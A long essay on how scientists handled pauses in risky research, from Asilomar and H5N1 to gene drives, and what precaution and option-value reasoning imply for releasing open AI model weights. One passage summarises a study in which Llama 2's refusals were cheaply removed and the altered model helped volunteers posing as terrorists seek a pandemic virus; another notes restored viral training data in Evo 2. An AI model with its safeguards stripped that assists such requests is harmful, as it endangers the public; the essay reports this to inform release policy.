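On 20 May 2010 Venter's institute announced a bacterial cell controlled by a genome that its researchers had assembled from scratch. President Barack Obama asked for an ethical review the same day, according to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *New Directions* (2010). The commission had six months to complete the review, as its chair, Amy Gutmann, recounts in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*, and saw no need for a moratorium. The government requested it only after the cell existed, more than ten years after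 Cho and colleagues set out the ethical issues.

### H5N1 influenza

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. That December the board advised the journals Science and Nature to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

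The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, to give governments and the public time to discuss them. The halt lasted a year, but the dispute over the two papers ended sooner. In February a small meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing them in full. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

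The board had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than it had feared, and that the details might help countries spot dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Leaving out the methods made sense only if health officials who needed them could still get them, and the US government had found no workable way to limit who received them.

The researchers ended their own halt in January 2013, saying that several governments had set conditions for the work. The general public, who would bear the risk of a pandemic, had little part in these decisions. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch still doubted that the public health benefits justified making such viruses at all.

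Laboratory accidents reopened the question in 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1. That October, the White House froze new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) contrasts this freeze, which lasted until 2017, with the limits on publication, which lasted only a few months. The US health department then introduced a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. The government announced a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal funding for dangerous research of this kind suspended again until officials had written stricter rules.

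American officials have revised the review procedure for risky virus research several times without settling whether anyone should make a virus more transmissible to learn how to fight it. Because the procedure is tied to federal funding, a laboratory that doesn't need that money can avoid much of the review.

### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing DNA, raised the prospect of changing human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. In March 2015 a group of prominent biologists called for a worldwide moratorium on such changes. They included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that laboratory research could continue, but that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was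 "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The second condition went well beyond anything at Asilomar. But the organisers did not say whose agreement counted, whether it had to be national or global, or how anyone would know it had been reached.

In 2015 an international summit on human gene editing concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until safety and efficacy issues were resolved and there was broad societal consensus. Neither condition had been met in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The consent form their parents signed described the project as AIDS vaccine development, and the girls, who will live with the result, could not be asked. Scientists around the world condemned the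 experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Official bodies had begun to soften the consensus condition even before the births. In 2017 the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. They called for continuing public discussion but did not require consensus first. In 2020 an international commission, convened by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society, asked for "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow heritable editing. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called the practice "unacceptable at this time" and said that public discussion should continue. Completing a dialogue is much easier than reaching a consensus, but a government can hear mostly objections and go ahead anyway.

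Others tried to make the stronger condition workable. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists proposed a moratorium on heritable editing of perhaps five years, after which a country could proceed only if it had broad consensus at home. The political scientist John Dryzek and co-authors proposed a global citizens' assembly, which would at least give ordinary people from many countries a place to deliberate. In November 2026, nearly 11 years after the Washington summit, the University of the Witwatersrand reported on a national dialogue about whether South Africa should allow heritable editing at all.

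The halt has mostly held, and He's experiment remains the only confirmed case of births from edited embryos. Laws have probably done more to prevent such births than the summit has. About 70 countries forbid the practice, and many banned it before CRISPR existed.

### The SCoPEx experiment

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, a Harvard team planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The direct physical risk was tiny, and opponents objected mainly to where the research might lead. They worried that governments expecting a technical fix might do less to cut emissions, and argued that no institution had the authority to adjust the climate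 on everyone's behalf.

Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019 to review the experiment's safety and how the team consulted the public. The team then arranged a test flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for the summer of 2021. The balloon would not release any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the committee, whose members were largely American, recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, canceled the flight. The team never flew the experiment, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

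This is the clearest of the five cases in which people left out of a decision managed to change it, but they blocked only one project and the wider dispute went on. In 2022, while SCoPEx was on hold, the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, with no comparable review. Mexico's government announced a ban in response. Harvard's team, which had agreed to take advice, had planned a more careful and more informative experiment.

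### Why some halts held

| Case | Length of the halt | Who could enforce it | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | About seven months for most work | Fellow scientists, then the NIH through its grants | Rules for laboratory safety |
| Minimal genome | Up to three years, partly for other reasons | Nobody but Venter | Little, since the review left the main worries open |
| H5N1 | One year by researchers, then three years by the US government | Fellow scientists, then US funders | How to review experiments |
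| Heritable editing | Since 2015, with one known breach | National governments | That it is not yet safe, but not whether it is right |
| SCoPEx | Three years, then cancellation | Harvard and its Swedish partner | The fate of one experiment |

Scientists complied most fully with the halts of 1974 and 2012, when few people could do the experiments and most of them knew one another. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" worked on recombinant DNA at the time. The technique was easy once a scientist had the materials, but many had to ask Berg for them. The same agencies paid for most of the work, so a scientist who defied the halt risked losing their reputation and funding. He Jiankui and Make Sunsets could get what they needed without asking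 anyone who had called for restraint.

The scientists could also end a halt over safety by testing the risk. For example, they could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and relax the rules if the bacteria died. Nobody has a comparable test for whether parents may alter their descendants' genes. Berg thought that an Asilomar conference on embryonic stem cells or heritable editing would end in acrimony, and that only politics and majority rule could produce a compromise. Grace reports that an attempt to copy Asilomar for stem-cell research failed because the controversy was not scientific.

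Several of Asilomar's organisers met in 2000 to ask whether their model still worked. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the participants thought that opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and that commercial interests had compromised scientists' claim to govern themselves.

### Which of these conditions apply to copyable software

The few organisations that can train a leading AI model could in principle agree to hold one back, as Berg's circle did. But biologists in 1974 needed physical materials as well as instructions, whereas anyone with a model's weights already has the model. Such an agreement would therefore stop working for a model once its developer published the weights. Even before release, agreement is harder to reach than it was in 1974, because the developers are competing companies in rival countries. The geneticists also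 competed, but they shared journals, conferences and often a funder.

No funder has as much power over AI developers as the NIH had over molecular biologists, because AI developers depend on investment and sales. Governments could put pressure on them through contracts, access to computing chips or the law. This might work on established companies, since talk of personal liability helped to end the deadlock at Asilomar, and biotechnology firms followed the NIH's guidelines while Congress was considering binding laws. Such pressure would have much less effect on an anonymous person who alters a downloaded model.

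Asilomar's method of matching containment to risk suits hosted models fairly well. A developer can start with strict limits and relax them as evidence comes in. It can also tighten them after a mistake, which it cannot do once the weights are open. The closest equivalent to a weakened bacterium is a model trained without dangerous material, but an early attempt at this was discouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that generates DNA sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put that data back and posted the result, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025).

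Of the five cases, the H5N1 dispute is the closest to the argument over open weights, because it was about publishing information that nobody could take back. The advisory board could not find a way for health officials to benefit from the missing details without seeing them, but AI developers can host a model and let people use it without giving them the weights. Hosted access makes waiting for the weights easier for those people, but it helps less if they need to inspect or change the model themselves.

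Grinbaum and Adomaitis would go further by applying to language models the seven categories of worrying research that the biosecurity board drew up for biology. They do not expect this to halt research, and they value it partly because it would make the public and politicians more aware of what the technology could do.

Berg's explanation of why people trusted the scientists doesn't fit the dispute over open weights well. The 1974 signatories were giving up experiments they wanted to do, whereas companies on each side of this dispute are arguing for what would help their own business, even if they are sincere.

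In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Blue and Hogan see in the letter the same faith in experts and industry that they criticise in Asilomar. Asilomar's experts obtained the halt they wanted, but no leading AI developer announced a pause after the letter. Most of the signatories were asking others to stop work, and they had no equivalent of the NIH that could make a pause a condition of funding.

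## What happened when other sciences worked on ethics and openness together?

Researchers in several fields kept working and publishing while people still argued about the ethics. The Human Genome Project funded ethics research alongside the science. A separate project on human genetic diversity met fierce opposition because its planners had not first consulted the people whose DNA they wanted. Cryptographers and computer security researchers came to see publication as a way to keep people safe. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued that scientists who want to alter wild species should publish their plans before they begin.

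### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. Two years earlier, James Watson, who led the NIH's part of it, had promised to spend some of the budget on studying its effects on society. People feared that employers and insurers would turn applicants away because of their genes, and American states had once used genetics to justify sterilising people. The resulting programme, known as ELSI, studied the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. It began with 3 per cent of the NIH's genome budget and soon received 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. By 2020 it was spending about $22 million a year, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

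Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with better consent forms, rules for stored tissue samples, and evidence that helped defeat Myriad Genetics' gene patents in the US Supreme Court. They also credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. However, ELSI funds the Stanford centre that produced this account, and it is hard to say how much the programme contributed to the law. The law came five years after the Human Genome Project finished. The delay did less damage than it might have because the reference sequence contained no information about any particular customer, and because governments can easily regulate employers and insurers.

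The programme had no say over the sequencing. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that the programme put too little effort into steering the research and could not be independent while it was part of the project. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired ELSI's working group, resigned and accused the NIH's genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and statements. The remaining members left after a review proposed restructuring the group.

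Andrews later reported that Watson had told a meeting he wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand, from someone who had fallen out with the project. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article about a later ethics programme, quotes Watson as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked".

The project's rule on openness had much more force. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed that large laboratories should put human DNA sequence online as they produced it, preferably every day. Biologists normally released such data when they published a paper. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to scientists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished data to catch mistakes and avoid doing the same work twice. Daily release also made genes harder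 to patent, because an invention must be new to be patented and a published sequence no longer counted as new.

Some leading geneticists disliked the rule. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, supported open data but thought a laboratory needed more than a day to check whether its machines were working. He objected to the "unwise conversion of a technical issue into a moral one". Craig Venter and Mark Adams, whose laboratory took a rival approach, did not mind others releasing data nightly but opposed requiring everyone to do it.

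The rule prevailed because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Laboratories that refused to share risked losing their place in the project, and Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data policies. The funders could have given the ethics programme similar backing, for example by making some grants depend on its approval, but they used it for advice.

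### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In 1991 a group led by the Stanford geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza proposed a separate survey of human genetic variation, to study how people had evolved and migrated. An early plan was to sample 25 people in each of 400 populations, many of them Indigenous. By February 1993 the scientists had held three planning workshops, one of them largely about ethics, but had not consulted Indigenous peoples.

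Rodrigo Contreras of the World Council of Indigenous Peoples told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that Indigenous people were quite able to make an informed decision about taking part, and objected that others had started without them. He also feared that governments might use findings about a people's origins to force them off their land. Henry Greely, the law professor who coordinated the project's work on ethics, replied that its planners were still looking for money to attend Indigenous conferences and ask for views.

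In June 1993, more than 150 delegates from 14 countries met in New Zealand and issued *The Mataatua Declaration on Cultural and Intellectual Property Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, which called for a halt to the Human Genome Diversity Project until its implications had been "thoroughly discussed, understood and approved by indigenous peoples". In February 1995, eighteen organisations from the Americas went further. Their *Declaration of Indigenous Peoples of the Western Hemisphere* rejected all programmes involving genetic technology and listed informed consent among the "tools of legalized western deception and theft". The scientists could try to meet the condition set in 1993, but better consent forms would not have satisfied the signatories of the 1995 declaration.

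In an interview published as *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project* (Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2026), the geneticist Mary-Claire King, one of the project's leaders, recalled that "the idea of community consent was real from the very beginning". Her account is compatible with the criticism, because the scientists would already have decided the project's purpose and methods by the time they asked each community whether it would give samples.

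The National Research Council's *Evaluating Human Genetic Diversity* (1997), a review for the US government, found no sharply defined proposal to assess because the planners disagreed about what they were proposing. It supported this kind of research and called early and continued consultation mandatory. But it described always requiring consent from both the group and the individual as "too extreme", so a community's objection would not automatically stop a member from taking part.

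The National Research Council also said that when researchers cannot specify a project's goals well enough to estimate its effects, reviewers should assume the lowest expected benefits and the highest expected risks. That standard would be hard for an open-weight model to meet, since its developer cannot list what people will do with it.

The project never secured significant government funding. Ramachandran and Rosenberg attribute this partly to the NIH's genome institute, which preferred to design its own survey. Scientists used their own laboratories' money to assemble a smaller collection, which held 1,064 cell lines by 2002, and geneticists have relied on it ever since. Indigenous communities in Australia called the project the "vampire project", and *Inclusion of Indigenous Australians in biobanks* describes a lasting effect on attitudes to genetic research there. This distrust also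 harms Indigenous Australians, because medicine that draws on genetic research serves them less well.

### Cryptography

In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had almost all of the country's expertise in codes. Then university researchers began to publish their own work on the subject. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who helped invent the method that now protects online payments, tried to avoid conflict by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that discussing such work at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, and Hellman presented the work.

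George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order instead. The order, issued under a 1951 law, barred him from describing the invention to anyone except federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The government withdrew the order after protests. When critics said the government had too much control over such research, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, replied that "my concern is that the government has too little". But by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

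The NSA asked Congress for new powers, failed to get them, and settled for a voluntary system, according to The Encryption Compendium, a website that summarises documents on encryption policy. From 1981, researchers could send the agency papers before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but they were free to refuse.

Many researchers resisted even voluntary review by the NSA. They were used to publishing without permission, and the mathematician Susan Landau protested in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that her field had been free of government restraint until then. The NSA also had an interest in the result, because strong public codes made its own work harder. Researchers argued that weak codes endangered the country too, since banks and businesses depended on codes. The NSA would not say which results were sensitive, so researchers had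 to place a good deal of trust in it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, judged that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company held it back. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it online, and after that the agency could do little. By 1997 the US government was inviting cryptographers from any country to propose a new national encryption standard and to attack one another's proposals in public, and it later chose a Belgian design.

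Publication prevailed in cryptography partly because it made ciphers better. People trust a cipher when many experts have tried and failed to break it, and those experts need to see the cipher to try. Outsiders can similarly find faults in an open model. But cryptographers usually test a cipher before anyone depends on it, whereas outsiders usually get a model's weights only when everybody else does.

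### Software vulnerabilities

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program can warn the company that made it or make the flaw public. In the 1990s many companies ignored private warnings, so some researchers published the details at once. This put pressure on companies to repair the flaws, but attackers could also use the details.

Most of the field now follows a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher warns the company privately and sets a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the company releases a patch in that time, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that people can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the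 company only seven days to fix it.

Each day that researchers wait to publish a flaw gives the company more time to write and test a patch. Meanwhile, users who don't know about the flaw can't protect themselves from anyone else who has found it. The best time to publish is when waiting another day would add as much expected harm as it prevents. That time comes sooner if attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves, and later if the flaw is hard to fix. The researchers who discovered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, waited about seven months to publish.

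The deadline matters because a company may otherwise be slow to fix a flaw, since it pays for the repair while its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that publishing a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft patched the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, but WannaCry still spread to more than 200,000 computers that May. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, and AI models that write attack code should make this faster.

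An open model has no full equivalent of a software patch, because someone who uses the model for fraud, unlike the owner of a vulnerable computer, has every reason to keep the old version. Victims have to be protected in other ways. If a model is good at breaking into software, defenders can repair that software before the weights are released. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 left little time for that, since a company may get 90 days to repair one flaw and the model's early trials had found more than 2,000. For other harms, such as sexual images of real people, it is hard to say what defenders would do with a head start of any length.

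### Gene drives

An animal normally passes on a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself into the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it does the animals some harm. Scientists hope to use gene drives against malaria by altering or suppressing the mosquitoes that carry it. A few escaped animals might be enough to start the spread, and mosquitoes can carry a drive across national borders.

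In 2014 Esvelt, then at Harvard, and his colleagues described how to build gene drives with CRISPR before they had made one in an animal, because they wanted a public discussion of the risks first. Scientists usually keep their plans quiet until they have results, for fear that a competitor will get there first. Esvelt argued that this habit is indefensible when a laboratory accident could change the environment other people share. Those people should hear about an experiment while they can still object to it. Open plans also let other scientists point out dangers the researchers have missed.

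The following year, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, reported a gene drive that they had developed independently in fruit flies, which escape easily. The episode supported Esvelt's point, since few outsiders had known about the experiment and been able to comment on it. Scientists from both groups then joined others in recommending that laboratories use several kinds of containment at once.

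Esvelt tried his approach on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two Massachusetts islands where Lyme disease is common. In 2016 he asked residents whether they would want mice engineered to resist the infection, which ticks pick up from mice and pass to people. He had not yet made the mice, and he promised to drop the idea if the islanders rejected it. Many preferred mice that carried only mouse DNA, so his team changed its plans. At Asilomar, by contrast, the scientists had worked out their rules mostly among themselves.

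An island with town meetings is an unusually easy place to do this. A gene drive in African mosquitoes could affect people in many countries. They might disagree about it, and it is unclear whose refusal should count. Esvelt's approach is also hard for scientists to adopt when their careers depend on publishing first, unless funders or journals require all their competitors to follow it too.

Announcing a plan gives away some knowledge, so Esvelt had to judge whether it was safe. He thought gene drives would be poor weapons because they need many generations to spread, scientists can detect them by sequencing DNA, and a second drive can overwrite the first. He has taken the opposite view of research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, because a virus can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

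### Plans, knowledge and working tools

Esvelt's proposal for the islands, Merkle's paper and a published model are all examples of openness, but they leave other people with different amounts of work to do. Someone who reads a plan can object to it while the planners can still change their minds. Nobody can take back published knowledge, but a reader needs skill, and sometimes a laboratory, to use it, whereas someone with a working tool only has to run it.

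American officials once tried to draw a legal line between knowledge and tools. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed code for several ciphers, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed an arms export licence. The distinction looked absurd, because someone with enough patience could type the code from the book onto a disk. The gap between knowledge and tool is much wider for a large AI model. A research paper may explain how a developer trained its model, but a reader who wants to reproduce it still needs the data, engineers and a great deal of money, none of which are needed to download the weights.

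An open-weight release is therefore most like publishing a working tool. It also provides knowledge, since researchers can study the weights to learn how the model behaves, but people who only want to use the model can download the same files.

Esvelt treats the two kinds of openness differently. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger, Esvelt and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 and a version that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. Seventeen volunteers pretended to be terrorists who wanted the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The original model nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. No volunteer obtained everything they needed in the one to three hours allowed, though one came very close.

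Removing the refusals had cost about $200, whereas Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on computing to train the model. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of much more capable models would spread the ability to obtain such viruses, however good the original safeguards were. Their experiment had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so it does not show how much the model added, but it is better evidence of how cheaply someone can change a published tool.

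The case for openness in cryptography applies only partly to AI models. The NSA was trying to hold back ideas that a good mathematician elsewhere might have worked out with pencil and paper. Only a few organisations can build a model like the one whose weights a developer withholds, so the delay may last longer, at least until a competitor publishes a similar model.

A developer could also publish its plans without publishing the weights. Before training a model, it could say what it intended to build, how it would test the model and what might persuade it not to release the weights. BigScience came fairly close to this with BLOOM. Competitors would learn something from the announcement, which is a real disadvantage for a company. It would also do little for the people affected unless their objections could change the outcome. The islanders knew that Esvelt had promised to stop if they said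 no. Z.ai gave the public two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's weights, but it did not ask whether it should publish them.

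## When the ethics are uncertain, should developers wait or release?

Developers about to publish a model's weights can rarely say how likely the release is to cause serious harm. Regulators have faced similar decisions about chemicals, medicines and forests, and philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for making them. These rules support waiting when a review has a fair chance of finding a serious danger within a limited time, but they give much less support to waiting until people agree about the ethics.

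### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. The 1998 Wingspread statement, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists in Wisconsin, goes further by calling for precautions against threats to health or the environment in general and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

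The Rio version of the precautionary principle would rule out one bad argument for releasing an open model, that a developer may publish the weights because nobody has proved them dangerous. It would not specify how long to wait or what to look for. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would withhold the weights until it had shown that publishing them was safe enough.

Part of the case for precaution is historical. Regulators ignored early warnings about asbestos, for example, until it had done severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics describe as excessive precaution. He found that the authorities had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easy to reverse, such as putting warning labels on products containing saccharin. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was also mild and easy to reverse, since it held up other researchers for some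 months and the company could end it at any time.

A developer still needs a rule for when to be cautious. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. It is far too cautious as a rule for every decision. If one option yields either 7 or 6 points and another yields either 15 or 5, a follower of maximin takes the first, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6.

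The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, they are:

- The people deciding have no reliable idea of the probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
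- Those outcomes are realistic.

GPT-2 would probably have failed Gardiner's third condition, because more fake news is bad but hardly unacceptable in his sense. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would meet it, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. The condition about gains is harder to judge. If hosted access gives people nearly everything they would get from the weights, they lose little by waiting for the weights. But a hospital that cannot send patients' records to another company's servers may lose a lot. Critics of restriction also deny that caution guarantees an acceptable minimum, because they think lasting control of AI by a few companies would be unacceptable too.

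*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that people take precautions in several different ways and that no single rule captures them all. That may be right, but Gardiner's conditions still help to show why two people disagree about a release.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have an argument for waiting that doesn't depend on a special fear of the worst case. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when one choice is permanent and the other leaves time to learn, the reversible choice has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

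The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest of uncertain value that its owner could clear for farmland. In the guide's invented numbers, an owner who waits and then clears the forest ends up with 140. Keeping it instead yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits can learn the forest's value, then keep a valuable forest or clear a poor one. An owner who clears it at once gives up that choice. Economists call the value of being able to wait and learn the quasi-option value, or loosely the option value.

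Publishing a model's weights is like clearing the forest, and withholding them for now is like leaving it standing.

Suppose a developer thinks that releasing a model has a 90 per cent chance of a benefit of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 50, in arbitrary units. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so a developer whose only options were to release now or never would release. But suppose it can also spend a year reviewing the model first, and that the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth.

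| Choice | Result if the model is safe | Average result if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect review | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wait for a review that catches half of harmful releases | 9 | −25 | 5.6 |
| Wait for a useless review | 9 | −50 | 3.1 |

With a perfect review, the developer stops every harmful release and no safe ones, so waiting is worth 8.1, compared with 4 for releasing now. With a useless review, the developer only loses a year, and waiting is worth 3.1. If the review catches a share *q* of harmful releases and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth 3.1 + 5*q*, so it is better than releasing now when the review catches more than 18 per cent of harmful releases.

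This threshold is low, but false alarms raise it quickly. Stopping a safe model means a loss of only 9, compared with 50 for missing a harmful one, but safe models are nine times as common in this example. If the review wrongly stops one safe model in ten, it must catch more than 34 per cent of the harmful ones before waiting is worthwhile.

In practice the 10 per cent chance of harm would be a guess, and a developer might be unable to say whether the real figure was 5 or 25. Without a review, releasing is better than never releasing only if the chance of harm is below about 17 per cent, so the developer could not tell whether to release. With a review that catches half of harmful releases and raises no false alarms, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of harm is above about 4 per cent. Both 5 and 25 per cent are above that threshold, so the developer can know that the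 review is worth doing despite the uncertainty.

A rival's release can remove the gain from waiting. Suppose another company is certain to publish an equivalent open model halfway through the year, and that its model will be harmful if the developer's is. If the models are harmful, the public suffers the loss of 50 anyway, because the review finishes too late to prevent it. If they are safe, the public gets 9.5, because it has lost half a year's benefit. Waiting is then worth 3.55 however good the review is, which is less than the 4 from releasing at once.

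If the rival is likely but not certain to publish, whether to wait depends on the quality of the review. Waiting for a perfect review is still better unless the rival's release is more than 90 per cent likely. If the review catches a quarter of harmful releases, waiting is better unless the rival's release is more than about 44 per cent likely. A developer that cites competition as a reason not to wait therefore needs some evidence of how soon competitors will catch up.

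The option value of waiting may also be small compared with other things that are hard to measure. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Similarly, an error in estimating a model's harm could easily be larger than the whole gain from waiting.

### The risks of waiting

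Delay can cause deaths as well as the loss of benefit described in the example. This is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) takes the strong principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation also creates risks, which the principle forbids too.

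Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the American government tried to ban asbestos, some likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

Developers can't decide whether to release an open model just by trying to avoid possible harm, because either choice could cause harm. Keeping GLM-5.2 closed might have prevented attacks on some companies, but it would have left Hugging Face without the model it used to investigate its own break-in.

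Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike a loss much more than they like a gain of the same size, so they pay attention to the harm a new technology might do and overlook the good it might do. This could easily happen with open models. Someone who loses money to a fraudster using such a model knows about the loss, while a patient whose doctor never got a useful tool will probably never hear of the tool.

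The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Sunstein has attacked a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to serious harm, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Steel adds a consistency test, which rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would also forbid. A developer that delays a release for fear of a pandemic would then have to ask whether the delay risks comparable harm. Months without a cheaper translation tool would not count, but leaving hospitals open to cyberattacks might.

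Sunstein calls weak forms of precaution sensible and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. His later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood spend resources to preserve the option of preventing it later. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, and it gives a developer reason to accept some losses from delaying release, but not unlimited losses.

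### Who has to prove what

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay on the AI commentary website AI Frontiers, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce more cheaply. Anyone who wants a restriction would first have to produce evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The essay compares AI with speech, groceries and electricity, which people would not let a government restrict without compelling evidence of harm.

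The comparison is selective, because governments also make companies test medicines and aircraft before selling them. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In August 2025, the essay said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. More than a year later, GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's simulated cyberattacks.

A high threshold of evidence also works badly when a decision is irreversible. If the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous comes from people using it to do damage, a government that waits for this evidence can restrict the next model but not the one already released.

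Supporters of precaution need a threshold too, or any frightening story would be enough to stop a release. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, observes that scholars on all sides seem to agree that precaution makes sense only against a realistic possibility of harm. The two camps therefore disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should have to find it.

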